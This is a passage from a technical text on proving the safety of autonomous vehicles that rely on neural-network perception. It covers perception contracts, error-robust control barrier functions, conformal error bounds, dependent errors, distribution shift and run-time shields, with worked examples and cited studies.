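| 500 | 2.45 m² | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

The car, track and error bounds are the same in every row. If safety required a distance of 15 cm, the analysis with 25 branches would fail to prove it and the others would succeed. A failed proof using sets is therefore weak evidence of danger, and it gives no estimate of how likely a crash is.

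### Working back from the proof to the network

So far the engineer has started from an error bound and checked whether the system is safe. She can also work backwards from the safety requirement to find how accurate the network has to be. Sayan Mitra, Chiao Hsieh, Angello Astorga and colleagues developed *perception contracts* to do this.

In the lane example, let y be the camera's estimate of the car's position x. The next position is x − 0.5y, which is within 1 m of the centre if y lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. The acceptable estimates run from −2 to 2 m for a car at the centre, and from 0 to 4 m for a car at the right edge, where x is 1. At that edge, the estimate can be up to 3 m too high, but it must not place the car left of the centre. An error of up to 1 m in either direction is safe everywhere in the lane, which is five times the 0.2 m assumed in the first proof.

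A perception contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state x and every environment under consideration, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement even if perception returns the most harmful estimate in M(x) at every step.

The proof of correctness involves only the controller and the dynamics, so the network can be any size. Engineers can use labelled images to test whether the network satisfies the contract. The contract also shows which errors matter. A network may violate it at the edge of the lane despite having a smaller average error than a network that satisfies it everywhere.

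Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, build contracts from data for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 m from the touchdown area, and for a drone that flies through a series of gates. One regression gives the centre of M(x), and another gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the sampled estimates. To be 95% confident that the true share is at most γ below the observed one, they need

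n = ln(1/0.05) / (2γ²)

samples. A γ of one percentage point takes about 15,000, and a tenth of a point takes 1.5 million. Strictly, the formula applies to a contract that was fixed before the sampling. The published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so an assessor should ask for a fresh test set, as with a policy chosen from a hundred candidates.

If the fitted contract is too loose to prove safety, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and tries again until the proof succeeds or it finds a case in which the system fails. For both aircraft, Li and colleagues found lighting or visibility conditions in which the fitted contract was enough to prove safety, and other conditions, such as a sun low on the horizon, that might make the system unsafe. This is a direct way to derive an operational design domain. But the contracts include only a chosen share of the estimates,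 so the proof does not cover the remaining estimates, even inside that domain.

The contract can also help while the system is running, when the true state x is unknown. The controller can't look up M(x), but it can work out which states are compatible with an estimate. If the lane camera is accurate to 0.2 m and reports 0.9 m, the car is between 0.7 and 1.1 m from the centre. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, make the controller act on the riskiest compatible state. They tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather, using 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation without the correction. With it, 33 stayed safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average. A trained Bayesian neural network supplied the sets of compatible states, and the paper attributes the other 12 violations to sets that did not contain the true state.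 The guarantee holds only if perception conforms to the contract, and in over a quarter of these difficult scenarios it seems not to have done so.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Computing reachable sets takes hours, which is far too slow for a vehicle that has to choose an action several times a second. A *control barrier function* replaces the calculation with one inequality per step. It is a function h of the state that is zero on the boundary of the safe region, positive inside it and negative outside. The controller may let h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

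rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, h may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe region stays there.

Many vehicles follow dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the action. The rate of change of h then has two parts. The usual notation is L_f h(x) for the part that comes from the vehicle's own motion and L_g h(x)u for the part that comes from the action. With perfect perception, the controller has to satisfy

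L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt this to a controller that knows only an estimate x̂ within a distance ε of the true state:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(A + B + C‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

A, B and C are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast L_f h, α(h) and L_g h can change as the state changes. ‖u‖ is the size of the action. The subtracted term is at least as large as any change that an error of size ε could cause, so an action that satisfies the second inequality also satisfies the first in the true state.

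Suppose a car approaches a stopped obstacle at a speed v that it can change instantly, and has to stay at least 5 m away. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the engineer can choose h = d − 5 and α(h) = 0.5h. With perfect perception the rule is v ≤ 0.5(d − 5). For this simple car A and C are zero and B is 0.5, so with an estimated distance d̂ the rule becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 5 − ε)

A larger error bound ε makes the car drive more slowly and can make it stop farther from the obstacle. At an estimated 15 m from the obstacle, the car may drive at 5 m/s if perception is perfect, at 4.5 m/s if ε is 1 m, and at 3 m/s if ε is 4 m. It stops when the estimated distance reaches 5 + ε. The true distance is then anywhere from 5 m to 5 + 2ε, so with an ε of 4 m the car may stop 13 m from the obstacle.

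For other vehicles the cost can be more serious, because of the term C‖u‖. It applies when the effect of an action depends on the state, and it penalises strong actions, including the emergency manoeuvres that a vehicle near the boundary needs. Once εC is at least as large as the size of L_g h(x̂), no action improves the left side of the inequality. The vehicle is then provably safe only if it would stay safe without any control. Dean and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error. A safe action exists as long as

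ε < max { ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / C, [L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))] / (A + B) }

The limit varies from state to state, as in a perception contract, and engineers can use it to decide where the network needs more training images.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe region limits its lean angle and how fast that angle changes. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured angle, a controller that used the ordinary inequality left the safe region, while the robust version with ε = 0.2 stayed inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the position and angle. The guarantee for this test isn't complete, because the researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, and a steeper slope could lie between the points. Designers also often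 let the controller violate the inequality for a large penalty, so that it always has an action to choose, but this gives up the strict guarantee.

### Where the error bound comes from

All these proofs assume a bound on the error. For a network, that bound has to come from data, and the network may make larger errors than any in the test set.

One option is to model the errors statistically. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) use a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a value and its uncertainty from similar examples. For each estimate, it gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The researchers train a controller to be safe for every state in the ellipsoid, and if training fails, they collect more samples and try again. The stated probability depends on the model's assumptions, which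 include normally distributed noise.

A fixed bound is especially doubtful for unfamiliar images. Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF* that researchers had tested measurement-robust barrier functions with constant offsets and classical regression rather than with deep networks, whose errors can far exceed the assumed bound in new conditions. Their method widens the margin when the network's output is uncertain.

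Conformal prediction assumes less about the shape of the errors, but it is easy to apply to the wrong quantity, such as the error at each step instead of the largest error in a run. Suppose an engineer calibrates an error bound that holds with probability 99% at each step, and the system runs for 100 steps. By the union bound, the probability that some error exceeds the bound is at most 100 × 1% = 100%, which is uninformative. If the errors were independent, all 100 would stay within the bound in 37% of runs. But every run could also contain exactly one excessive error, equally often at each step, in which case no run would stay within the bound even though each step meets its 99%.

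To get 99% for the whole run from the union bound, the engineer can allow each step only a hundredth of the 1%, so each step needs 99.99%. At that level, conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. Successive errors in a run depend on each other, so she needs 9,999 separate runs, each supplying one case for every step.

It is much cheaper to treat the whole run as one case. The engineer records the largest error in each run and calibrates on these values. If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, 99 runs are enough:

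| What the bound covers | Guarantee for a run of 100 steps | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of errors at each step | None | 99 |
| 99.99% of errors at each step | 99% | 9,999 |
| The largest error in 99% of runs | 99% | 99 |

Errors within a run may now depend on each other in any way. With 99 runs, the bound is the largest error in any of them, and the 99% is an average over possible calibration sets. The nested claim, with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs stay within the bound, requires 299 runs.

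### Error bounds that depend on the state

Calibrating on the worst moment of each run has a cost. If a lidar gives poor estimates near one corner of a track, the error bound from that corner applies everywhere, and the reachable sets grow accordingly. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore give different parts of the state space different bounds:

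1. Divide the states into M regions and share the permitted error probability α among them, for example α/M each.
2. For each calibration run and each region, record the largest error that occurred while the system was in that region.
3. In each region, calibrate a bound on these values at the region's share of α.
4. Compute the reachable sets, using the bound of whichever region the system may be in.

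By the union bound, all errors in a new run stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α. The union bound adds little conservatism here because it sums failure probabilities over a few regions instead of a hundred steps. With an α of 5% split equally among seven regions, the errors in each region may exceed their bound with a probability of about 0.71%.

The researchers choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far. It favours small bounds in regions that the system visits often and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow in the calculation. The guarantee requires separate data for the two steps, so the researchers choose the regions on one set of runs and calibrate the bounds on another.

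They first tested this on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark with a hill-climbing car like the one that Peper and colleagues simulated. One network estimates the car's position from camera images and another controls the thrust, while the controller receives the exact speed. Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images, although the position network's training images had no blur, and used half for calibration and half for testing. Each analysis covered 90 steps at 95% confidence. The reachable sets are ranges of positions on a track 1.8 units long:

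| Error bound | Widest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 |
| A bound that varies with time | 0.225 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Three regions chosen by the algorithm | 0.203 |
| Seven regions chosen by the algorithm | 0.115 |

With one global bound, the widest set covers more than half the track, which makes it of little use. Using a separate bound for each of seven well-chosen regions makes the widest set eight times narrower, but the calculation takes about five times as long because a set that overlaps several regions has to be analysed separately for each. A bound that varies only with time makes the widest set four times narrower than the global bound does, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on using the state.

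In the later study, Geng and colleagues allowed the regions to have unequal shares of α and compared the method with better-tuned versions of the time-based bound. On Mountain Car, the width of the widest set fell to 0.177 with the best time-based version. With seven regions it was still smaller, at about 0.115, and the total width over all steps was 21% smaller, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

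The racing car is a harder test. Its network receives 21 lidar distances, and a particle filter refines the network's estimates of heading and position relative to the reference path. The car takes one corner in 50 steps, or five seconds. Of 4,000 simulated runs, 1,000 served to choose the regions, 1,000 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them:

| Measure | Nine regions | Best time-based result |
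|---|---|---|
| Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Proven distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Test runs with all errors within the bounds | 97.5% | 95.6% |

The best time-based results in the table come from three versions of that method. The nine regions improve on these by half a percent in area and about a centimetre in distance, which hardly matters in practice. Errors stayed within the regions' bounds in more than the required 95% of runs, so the bounds could be somewhat tighter. Geng and colleagues report no result with a single global bound for this car, so the eightfold gain on Mountain Car may not be typical.

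Both guarantees apply only to runs with the same controller, the same kind of starting positions and the same image or lidar noise. A new controller would take the system through each region differently and could change the largest errors there. For such runs, an engineer could also count failures directly. If none of the 2,000 test runs had ended in a crash, the rule of three would put the crash probability below 0.15% with 95% confidence, while the reachable sets allow up to 5%. For bounding the probability alone, the direct count is better and needs no model of the dynamics. The proof adds that, as long as the errors stay within their bounds, the car keeps its distance from the walls for every starting position in the analysed range and every sequence of errors, including those that nobody has seen.

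### When an error falls outside the set

The proof covers only sequences in which every error is within the bound, so it does not apply if even one error is larger. The system may still be safe, however. Suppose the lane-keeping car has settled to within 0.2 m of the centre and its camera makes one error of 1.4 m, seven times the assumed limit. The car moves at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.8 m from the centre and stays in the lane. If later errors are within 0.2 m, its maximum distance from the centre falls to 0.5 m at the next step and then to 0.35 m. A second error of 1.4 m in the same direction immediately after the first could put the car 1.1 m from the centre, outside the lane.

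The Segway simulation includes such a case. The robust controller was designed for errors of at most 0.2, but the largest error in its camera test was 0.201, so the proof strictly didn't cover that run. The Segway still stayed in the safe region.

The probability of failure may therefore be far lower than the probability that some error leaves the set. How much lower depends on how large the excessive errors are, how often they occur together and where the system is at the time. A set model describes none of these. The engineer can still close part of the gap by choosing a better limit. With her assumed limit of 0.2 m for the lane camera, she has to count every run with a larger error as a possible failure. The contract showed that errors of up to 1 m are harmless in this loop, so she can raise the limit to 1 m and count only the runs that exceed it. Since this limit comes from the dynamics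 and not from the test data, she doesn't need conformal prediction to choose it, and can bound the share of runs that exceed it with an ordinary binomial interval.

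## Testing the assumptions: dependent errors and changed conditions

The crash probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ in the five-frame braking example is right only if misses are independent. A little fog is enough to make it too low by a factor of almost two million.

### One drive in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of drives are in fog, where the detector misses the obstacle in 90% of frames, and that it misses 1.1% in all other drives. The average miss rate is

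0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.011 = 0.0199

which is the 2% of the original example. But fog lasts for the whole approach, so the chance of five misses is

0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.011⁵ = 0.0059

or about one approach in 170.

The test data could look exactly as before. A thousand frames from a thousand different drives would include about ten in fog, with nine misses, and 990 others, with eleven misses. The analyst again counts 20 misses and gets an interval from 0.0123 to 0.0307, which correctly contains the average miss rate. With 100,000 frames of the same kind, the calculated bound on the chance of a crash would fall even further below the true chance, to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁹, while the true chance stayed at 0.0059.

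The mistake comes when the analyst raises the upper end to the fifth power. Each miss makes it more likely that the car is in fog, so the chance of another miss soon rises far above 0.0307:

| Misses so far | Chance that the car is in fog | Chance that the next frame is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 45% | 41% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 90% |

An interval that holds after any sequence of earlier frames needs an upper end of 0.9. The bound on the chance of a crash is then 0.9⁵ = 0.59. This bound is valid but a hundred times too high, because it is calculated as if every drive were in fog.

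A better remedy is to add the weather to the model as a hidden state, which affects the detector but which the car can't observe directly. The model draws the weather once per approach and uses a separate miss rate for each kind of weather, which gives 0.0059 again. This method works even with little data from fog. If ten of 1,000 test drives were in fog, a 95% interval for the share of foggy drives has an upper limit of 1.8%. An analyst who assumes the detector misses everything in fog then gets a crash bound of about 1.8%, only three times the true value. For longer trips, the model also needs probabilities for fog forming and lifting.

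A model can include a state for fog only if the analyst thought to record fog. Recording whole approaches instead of separate frames gives some protection against such omissions. About six in 1,000 approaches would contain five misses in a row, whatever the reason, and recording 500 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run. One such run would also refute the set model's rule that the detector never misses more than twice in a row.

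### Frames from the same drive

Test frames rarely come from a thousand different drives. It is much cheaper to drive 20 times and label 50 frames from each drive, but frames from one drive share their weather, so each additional frame adds less information. Statisticians express this as an *effective sample size*:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of frames, m the number per drive, and ρ the correlation between two frames from the same drive. In the fog example, ρ is about 0.40.

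| How the analyst collects 1,000 frames | Effective sample size | Chance that no drive is in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drives, 1 frame each | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 200 drives, 5 frames each | 384 | 13% |
| 20 drives, 50 frames each | 48 | 82% |

With 20 drives, the analyst most likely sees no fog and measures a miss rate of 1.1%. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives a narrow interval around the wrong number, because it treats all 1,000 frames as independent.

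Using the effective sample size gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but doesn't correct the crash probability. One miss in 48 independent frames gives an upper end of 11%, whose fifth power is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, still about 350 times too low. The formula corrects only for dependence among the test frames, and the crash probability depends on how often misses occur together within one approach on the road.

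### A new policy, new weather or an attacker

A model that fits the test data perfectly can still fail if conditions change afterwards. The controller receives the estimate h(g(s, e)), where s is the true state, e is everything else that affects the image, g is the sensor and h is the network. A new policy changes how often the system visits each state, new weather changes e, a new camera changes g, and retraining changes h. Scarbro and Mangal use *control-based shift* for a change in the visited states and *deployment shift* for a change in the errors made in a given state.

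A table with a separate row for each state stays valid under control-based shift, with two exceptions. If a row covers a range of states, such as all distances from 30 to 40 m, a new policy may keep the car at the bad end of that range. A policy can also change e, for instance by sending the car out at night.

Deployment shift is harder to deal with. Scarbro and Mangal argue that intervals offer some protection because they allow the true rates to differ from the estimates. That protection is largely accidental, since the width of a confidence interval depends on the number of test frames and not on how much the weather can change. For a miss rate of 2%, the upper end is 3.1% after 1,000 independent frames and 2.1% after 100,000, so the more the engineer tests, the less change in the weather the interval allows for. To protect against new conditions, she has to widen the intervals on purpose,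 for example by using the highest upper end from any condition she has tested.

An attacker chooses e instead of drawing it at random. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed limit sign in 85% of video frames from a moving car. Random test images almost never contain such stickers, so a test set of any practical size would suggest that this error almost never happens, even though it happens in most frames once someone puts up the stickers. An analyst could try to estimate the share of drives that someone will attack, but this share depends on people's decisions, and the number of attacked cars could jump from zero to thousands once a method is public.

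A set model suits deliberate attacks better, because a proof that covers every input in a set holds however the attacker chooses the input. But the set has to include the attack. The proofs that verifiers can complete for camera images mostly cover tiny changes to pixel values, while a sticker changes a few hundred pixels completely.

| Change | Fixed probabilities for each state | Intervals for each state | Error set |
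|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | Valid if each row covers similar states | Valid if each row covers similar states | Valid if the bound holds in every state the new policy visits |
| New weather, camera or network | Wrong | Valid if the intervals include the new rates | Valid if the new errors stay inside |
| Attacker | Meaningless | Valid if the upper ends hold under attack, which may require 100% | Valid for the changes that the proof covers |

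Operators can also respond to a new condition by avoiding it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected potentially untraversable water but continued at reduced speed. A count of missed detections would not have included this event, because the car detected the water. That day, Waymo restricted operation at times and places with a higher risk of flooded fast roads, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. The recall covers up to 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) listed the full remedy as still under development.

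### Checking a model against a new environment

Peper and colleagues try to measure whether an old model still fits after conditions change. Their method has three steps:

1. Abstraction: build an interval MDP from labelled data, with Clopper–Pearson intervals for the error probabilities in each cell.
2. Verification: let a model checker find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. The result is a bound of 1 − β.
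3. Validation: collect labelled runs in the new environment, and calculate how probable it is that the new error probabilities lie within the old intervals. The result is a *conformance confidence*, 1 − γ.

The validation step is Bayesian. For each state, it starts from a prior that treats all possible rows of error probabilities as equally likely, then updates it on the new counts. If the K possible errors occurred n₁, …, n_K times, the updated belief is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, with parameters 1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_K. The program draws many rows from this distribution. The conformance confidence for that state is the share of these rows that fit inside all the old intervals.

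The obstacle detector has only two possible outcomes, and the old interval for the probability of a miss runs from 0.0123 to 0.0307. If the detector again misses 20 of 1,000 frames in the new environment, the conformance confidence is 96%. If it misses 90 of 100, the confidence is practically zero. If there are only ten new frames and it misses none, the confidence is 16%. A low value can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there are too few data to tell.

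The first case study is a simulated agent that moves from one corner of a 12 × 12 square towards a waypoint at (10, 10). It succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting the barriers at the far edges. The agent knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint contains random noise, which decreases as the agent gets closer. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. At an α of 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the starting corner and 84% from (7.5, 7.5), the best of ten starting points.

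These bounds are far below the real success rate. In four sets of 1,000 runs in the unchanged environment, the agent always succeeded. The model included every real run that the researchers checked, but of all the transitions found in the model or the data, only about a fifth appeared in both. The worst-case calculation can therefore include many moves that the agent was never seen to make.

To test the validation step, the researchers added a constant offset to the waypoint estimates. All ten shifted environments got a conformance confidence of zero, while the four unshifted sets got between 65% and 78%. But the shifts were large. The smallest offset, 2.45 units, was more than the 2-unit distance that counts as arriving, and it cut the success rate to about half. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they couldn't be certain whether those environments lay outside the model. Engineers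 need the check most for these smaller shifts, because they would notice without any statistics that a robot was failing half its runs.

A separate comparison, also at an α of 0.05, shows how much the results depend on the grid:

| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 41% |

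The last row evidently comes from a different setting than the ten starting points, which also used tiles of 0.5 but gave at most 84%. Within the comparison, a change from 0.8 to 0.75 raised the bound tenfold, although the agent and its errors stayed the same.

The choice of α involves a similar trade-off. A smaller α widens the intervals, so new data fit inside them more easily, but the wider intervals also include worse error probabilities, which lowers the probability of success that the model checker can guarantee. A high conformance confidence may therefore only reflect a vague model. If every interval ran from 0 to 1, conformance would be 100% in any environment.

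The second case study is Mountain Car, with noise added to the camera images. The researchers collected 100 images in each of 1,008 tiles, and building the model took about five minutes. The probability of reaching the hilltop within 200 steps was at least 99.91% from two states they report, but in both, the car is already on the final slope, close to its top speed and a few steps from the goal. The car usually starts in the valley, where it has to rock back and forth many times using its position estimates. For validation, they used 50 runs with the same image noise as before and varied α. The test with shifted environments covers only the synthetic agent, whose errors come from a formula, so it gives little evidence of how well the check detects changed images.

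### From single states to the whole model

Peper and colleagues combine their figures into a nested claim that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. The claim is about the whole model, so it requires every row of the table to be right at the same time, which neither the intervals nor the conformance figures establish.

The intervals fall short because the published algorithm, as described earlier, doesn't divide α among the rows. The theorem is sound because it assumes that the whole model is correct with probability 1 − α, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. Scarbro and Mangal's union bound over all pairs of states and outputs ensures it, but widens the intervals moderately. For an error that occurs in 5 of a Mountain Car tile's 100 images, the interval's upper end is 14.5% with the correction within the row and 22% when α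 is divided among the whole table.

A more serious problem is that the conformance figures can hide poor results in almost half the states. Peper and colleagues usually report the median over all states, because states with little new data would otherwise dominate the result. In a model with 576 states, 287 could have a conformance of zero without changing the median. If fog affects the camera only at long range, the short-range states can keep the median high while the car fails to brake.

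Their formal guarantee uses a more conservative version based on the minimum conformance, but even a high minimum isn't enough to show that the whole model probably fits. If each of 576 states has a conformance of 99%, and the updated beliefs about them are independent, the probability that all of them fit is 0.99⁵⁷⁶, or 0.3%. To reach 95% for the whole model, each state would need about 99.991%. Even in the unshifted test, where conditions had not changed, the best median was 78%, so at least half the states had no more than that. Under the same independence assumption, the probability that the whole model fitted was below 10⁻³¹.

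Engineers can still use the median as a prompt to investigate, but it isn't a confidence level for the safety bound. If they have enough labelled data to check each state, they could compute new intervals from those data and run the model checker again. Another option is to draw complete tables from the updated beliefs and calculate the failure probability for each. The share of tables that meet the target directly estimates the probability that the system meets it, though this estimate depends on the prior. With this method, harmless changes in the errors also don't count against the system. At 15 seconds per calculation, about what the finest grids in the tile comparison needed, a thousand tables would take just over four hours.

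### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction fails if either kind of shift makes new cases no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Researchers have developed two well-known repairs, which provide quite different guarantees.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduces *weighted conformal prediction*, which applies when some kinds of input become more or less common but the relation between input and truth stays the same. The method weights each calibration case by the frequency of its kind of input under the new conditions divided by the frequency under the old ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration images show fog, and the manufacturer wants to sell the car in a region where 30% of images show fog. Each foggy image gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each clear one gets 0.70/0.99 ≈ 0.71.

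The threshold is now the lowest value that leaves at most a share α of the total weight above it. The total includes the new image, whose error is treated as infinite. If the new image shows fog, its weight of 30 raises the total from 1,000 to 1,030. For an α of 10%, cases with a total weight of up to 103 may lie above the threshold. The new image takes up 30 of this, and the remaining 73 leaves room for two foggy calibration images. For an α of 2%, the limit is 20.6, which is less than the new image's own weight, so the set has to include everything. Without weights, the same 1,000 images could support an α of 0.1%. The weighted result depends mostly on the foggy images, and the calibration data contain only ten of them.

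The method also requires the engineer to know the new frequencies or estimate them well. It doesn't work if the calibration images contain no fog, or if the same fog causes larger errors with a replacement camera.

*Adaptive conformal prediction*, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), makes no assumption about how conditions change. It starts with a target error rate α and adjusts the working rate αₜ after each case:

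αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and η is a chosen step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next set larger, and every correct set lets the next one shrink slightly. Over T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η) / (ηT)

This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent chooses. With a target of 1%, a starting rate of 1% and an η of 0.005, the bound is 199/T. After an hour at ten frames a second, the error rate is within about 0.6 percentage points of its target.

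The method guarantees a long-run average error rate, but a crash depends on errors at particular moments. Suppose αₜ is at 1% when the car enters fog, and the network's errors there are larger than any before. The first three sets miss the truth, after which αₜ is below zero and every set includes all possible values. For about 97 frames, or ten seconds, until αₜ is positive again, the sets give the car no usable information, yet the long-run average is still correct. The adjustment helps if the controller stops safely whenever a set includes all possible values, provided that the three wrong sets don't already cause a crash.

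Adaptive conformal prediction also requires feedback, soon after each prediction, on whether the set contained the true value. A delivery service can check its predicted travel times within the hour. The true position of an obstacle is usually not available to a car, though a close-range sensor may reveal it later. Yun and Azizan note this need for new true labels as a limitation of an earlier adaptive method for robots.

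| Method | Assumption | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | New cases exchangeable with the old | Coverage on average over new cases |
| Weighted | Known change in how common each kind of input is | Coverage on average under the new conditions |
| Adaptive | The truth is available after each case | Coverage on average over a long sequence |

### Margins that grow with the network's doubts

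If the true labels aren't available, the car has to rely on the network's own uncertainty to notice that conditions have changed. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested how reliable that is in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied blur, noise and other alterations of increasing strength to standard test images and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the alterations became stronger. Some methods, including temperature scaling, lost the advantage they had on unaltered images, while ensembles held up best overall. The problem persists in newer classifiers, where the corrections that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025 could also worsen calibration on severely altered images.

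Yun and Azizan's ATOM-CBF (2025) uses an uncertainty score without assuming that it is calibrated. It builds on the measurement-robust barrier functions that keep a vehicle safe for position errors up to a fixed ε, and replaces ε with a margin that changes from moment to moment:

1. On familiar data with known true states, divide each error by the network's uncertainty score for that case.
2. Take the largest of these ratios, separately for each quantity in the state.
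3. During operation, multiply the ratios by the current uncertainty score and combine the results into one margin.

The experiments used two kinds of score. One is the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks. The other, SCOD, needs only a single trained network and measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. For a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, the average SCOD score on familiar laser scans gives a distance margin of about 16 cm. On unfamiliar scans the score was roughly 2.5 times as high, which gives a margin of 39 cm. The ensemble's margin is about 18 cm on familiar scans, but its scores often rose tenfold or more on unfamiliar ones, which raises the margin above 1.7 m.

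The researchers trained the car's network to locate small round obstacles, then tested it with squares, triangles and stars up to 2 m wide. Each filter controlled 1,000 runs:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | True distance within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Adaptive margin, ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70% |

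The ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but its margins were so large that the car got stuck in two thirds of the runs. A score can evidently be good at detecting a change and still be unsuitable for setting a margin.

The last column is more surprising because the car never collided with SCOD, although the true distance lay outside the supposed error bound almost four fifths of the time and the true heading almost half the time. The safety proof for barrier functions requires the error to stay within the bound, so it can't explain these results. The filter's task was to keep the car from pointing at the obstacle, and a distance error may matter little if the heading is good enough. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage isn't their aim and describe their assurance as empirical. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a collision put the collision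 probability below 0.3% for this mixture of obstacles, but the result doesn't extend to other shapes.

The good results with SCOD also depend on which calibration cases the engineer leaves out. Yun and Azizan drop cases whose uncertainty score is more than one standard deviation from the average, about 15% of the total. Some of these combine a very low score with a considerable error, which greatly increases the largest ratio of error to uncertainty. With nearly all cases included, the car still never collided, but it reached the goal in only 28% of runs. The researchers treat the omitted cases as statistical outliers. For a safety argument, they are the most worrying cases in the data, because they show that the network can make considerable errors when its uncertainty score is low, and a margin based on that score is then too small.

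In another simulation, a four-legged robot had to avoid an obstacle it saw through a camera. The network had learned from clear images of a sphere, but the test used a cube in simulated fog. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 2% of runs under familiar conditions and in 97% in the fog. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it had no collisions in 100 foggy runs, which puts the collision probability below 3% with 95% confidence.

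## Restricting actions at run time: the models compared in one experiment

The filters that kept the simulated car and the four-legged robot from colliding are *shields*, run-time filters that block every action they cannot show to be safe enough. For a system with finitely many states, a shield can use any of the three error models. Scarbro and Mangal compared shields based on possible states, fixed probabilities and intervals on the same simulated systems, and tested a conformal shield separately.

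### Shields for a system whose state is uncertain

With perfect perception, a shield is just a table. The engineer chooses a set C of safe states, such as all positions on the taxiway, and permits an action a in state s if it leads to a state in C with at least a chosen probability γ:

Ω(s) = {a : P(next state is in C | s, a) ≥ γ}

For example, an aircraft that already points right may not turn right again if that would exceed the heading limit. When the controller proposes an action outside Ω(s), the shield replaces it with a permitted one. If Ω(s) is empty, the system is *stuck* and has to stop, alert a human operator or take some other emergency measure. Some earlier shields judge each action against the safest one available, so they always permit at least one action. But Scarbro and colleagues point out that even the safest action may be dangerous, so these shields give no overall guarantee.

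Classical shields are meant to ensure that nothing bad ever happens, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) write in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A shield often cannot guarantee this when it receives a network's output instead of the true state. Suppose a car waits at a junction. The road ahead is either clear or blocked and stays that way, and driving on is safe only if it is clear. The network outputs "clear" with probability 0.8 if the road is clear and 0.3 if it is blocked. Before the first output, the road is equally likely to be clear or blocked.

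The shield of Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tracks only which states are possible. If B is the present set of possible states, then after an action a and an output o the new set is

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and Z(o | s′) > 0}

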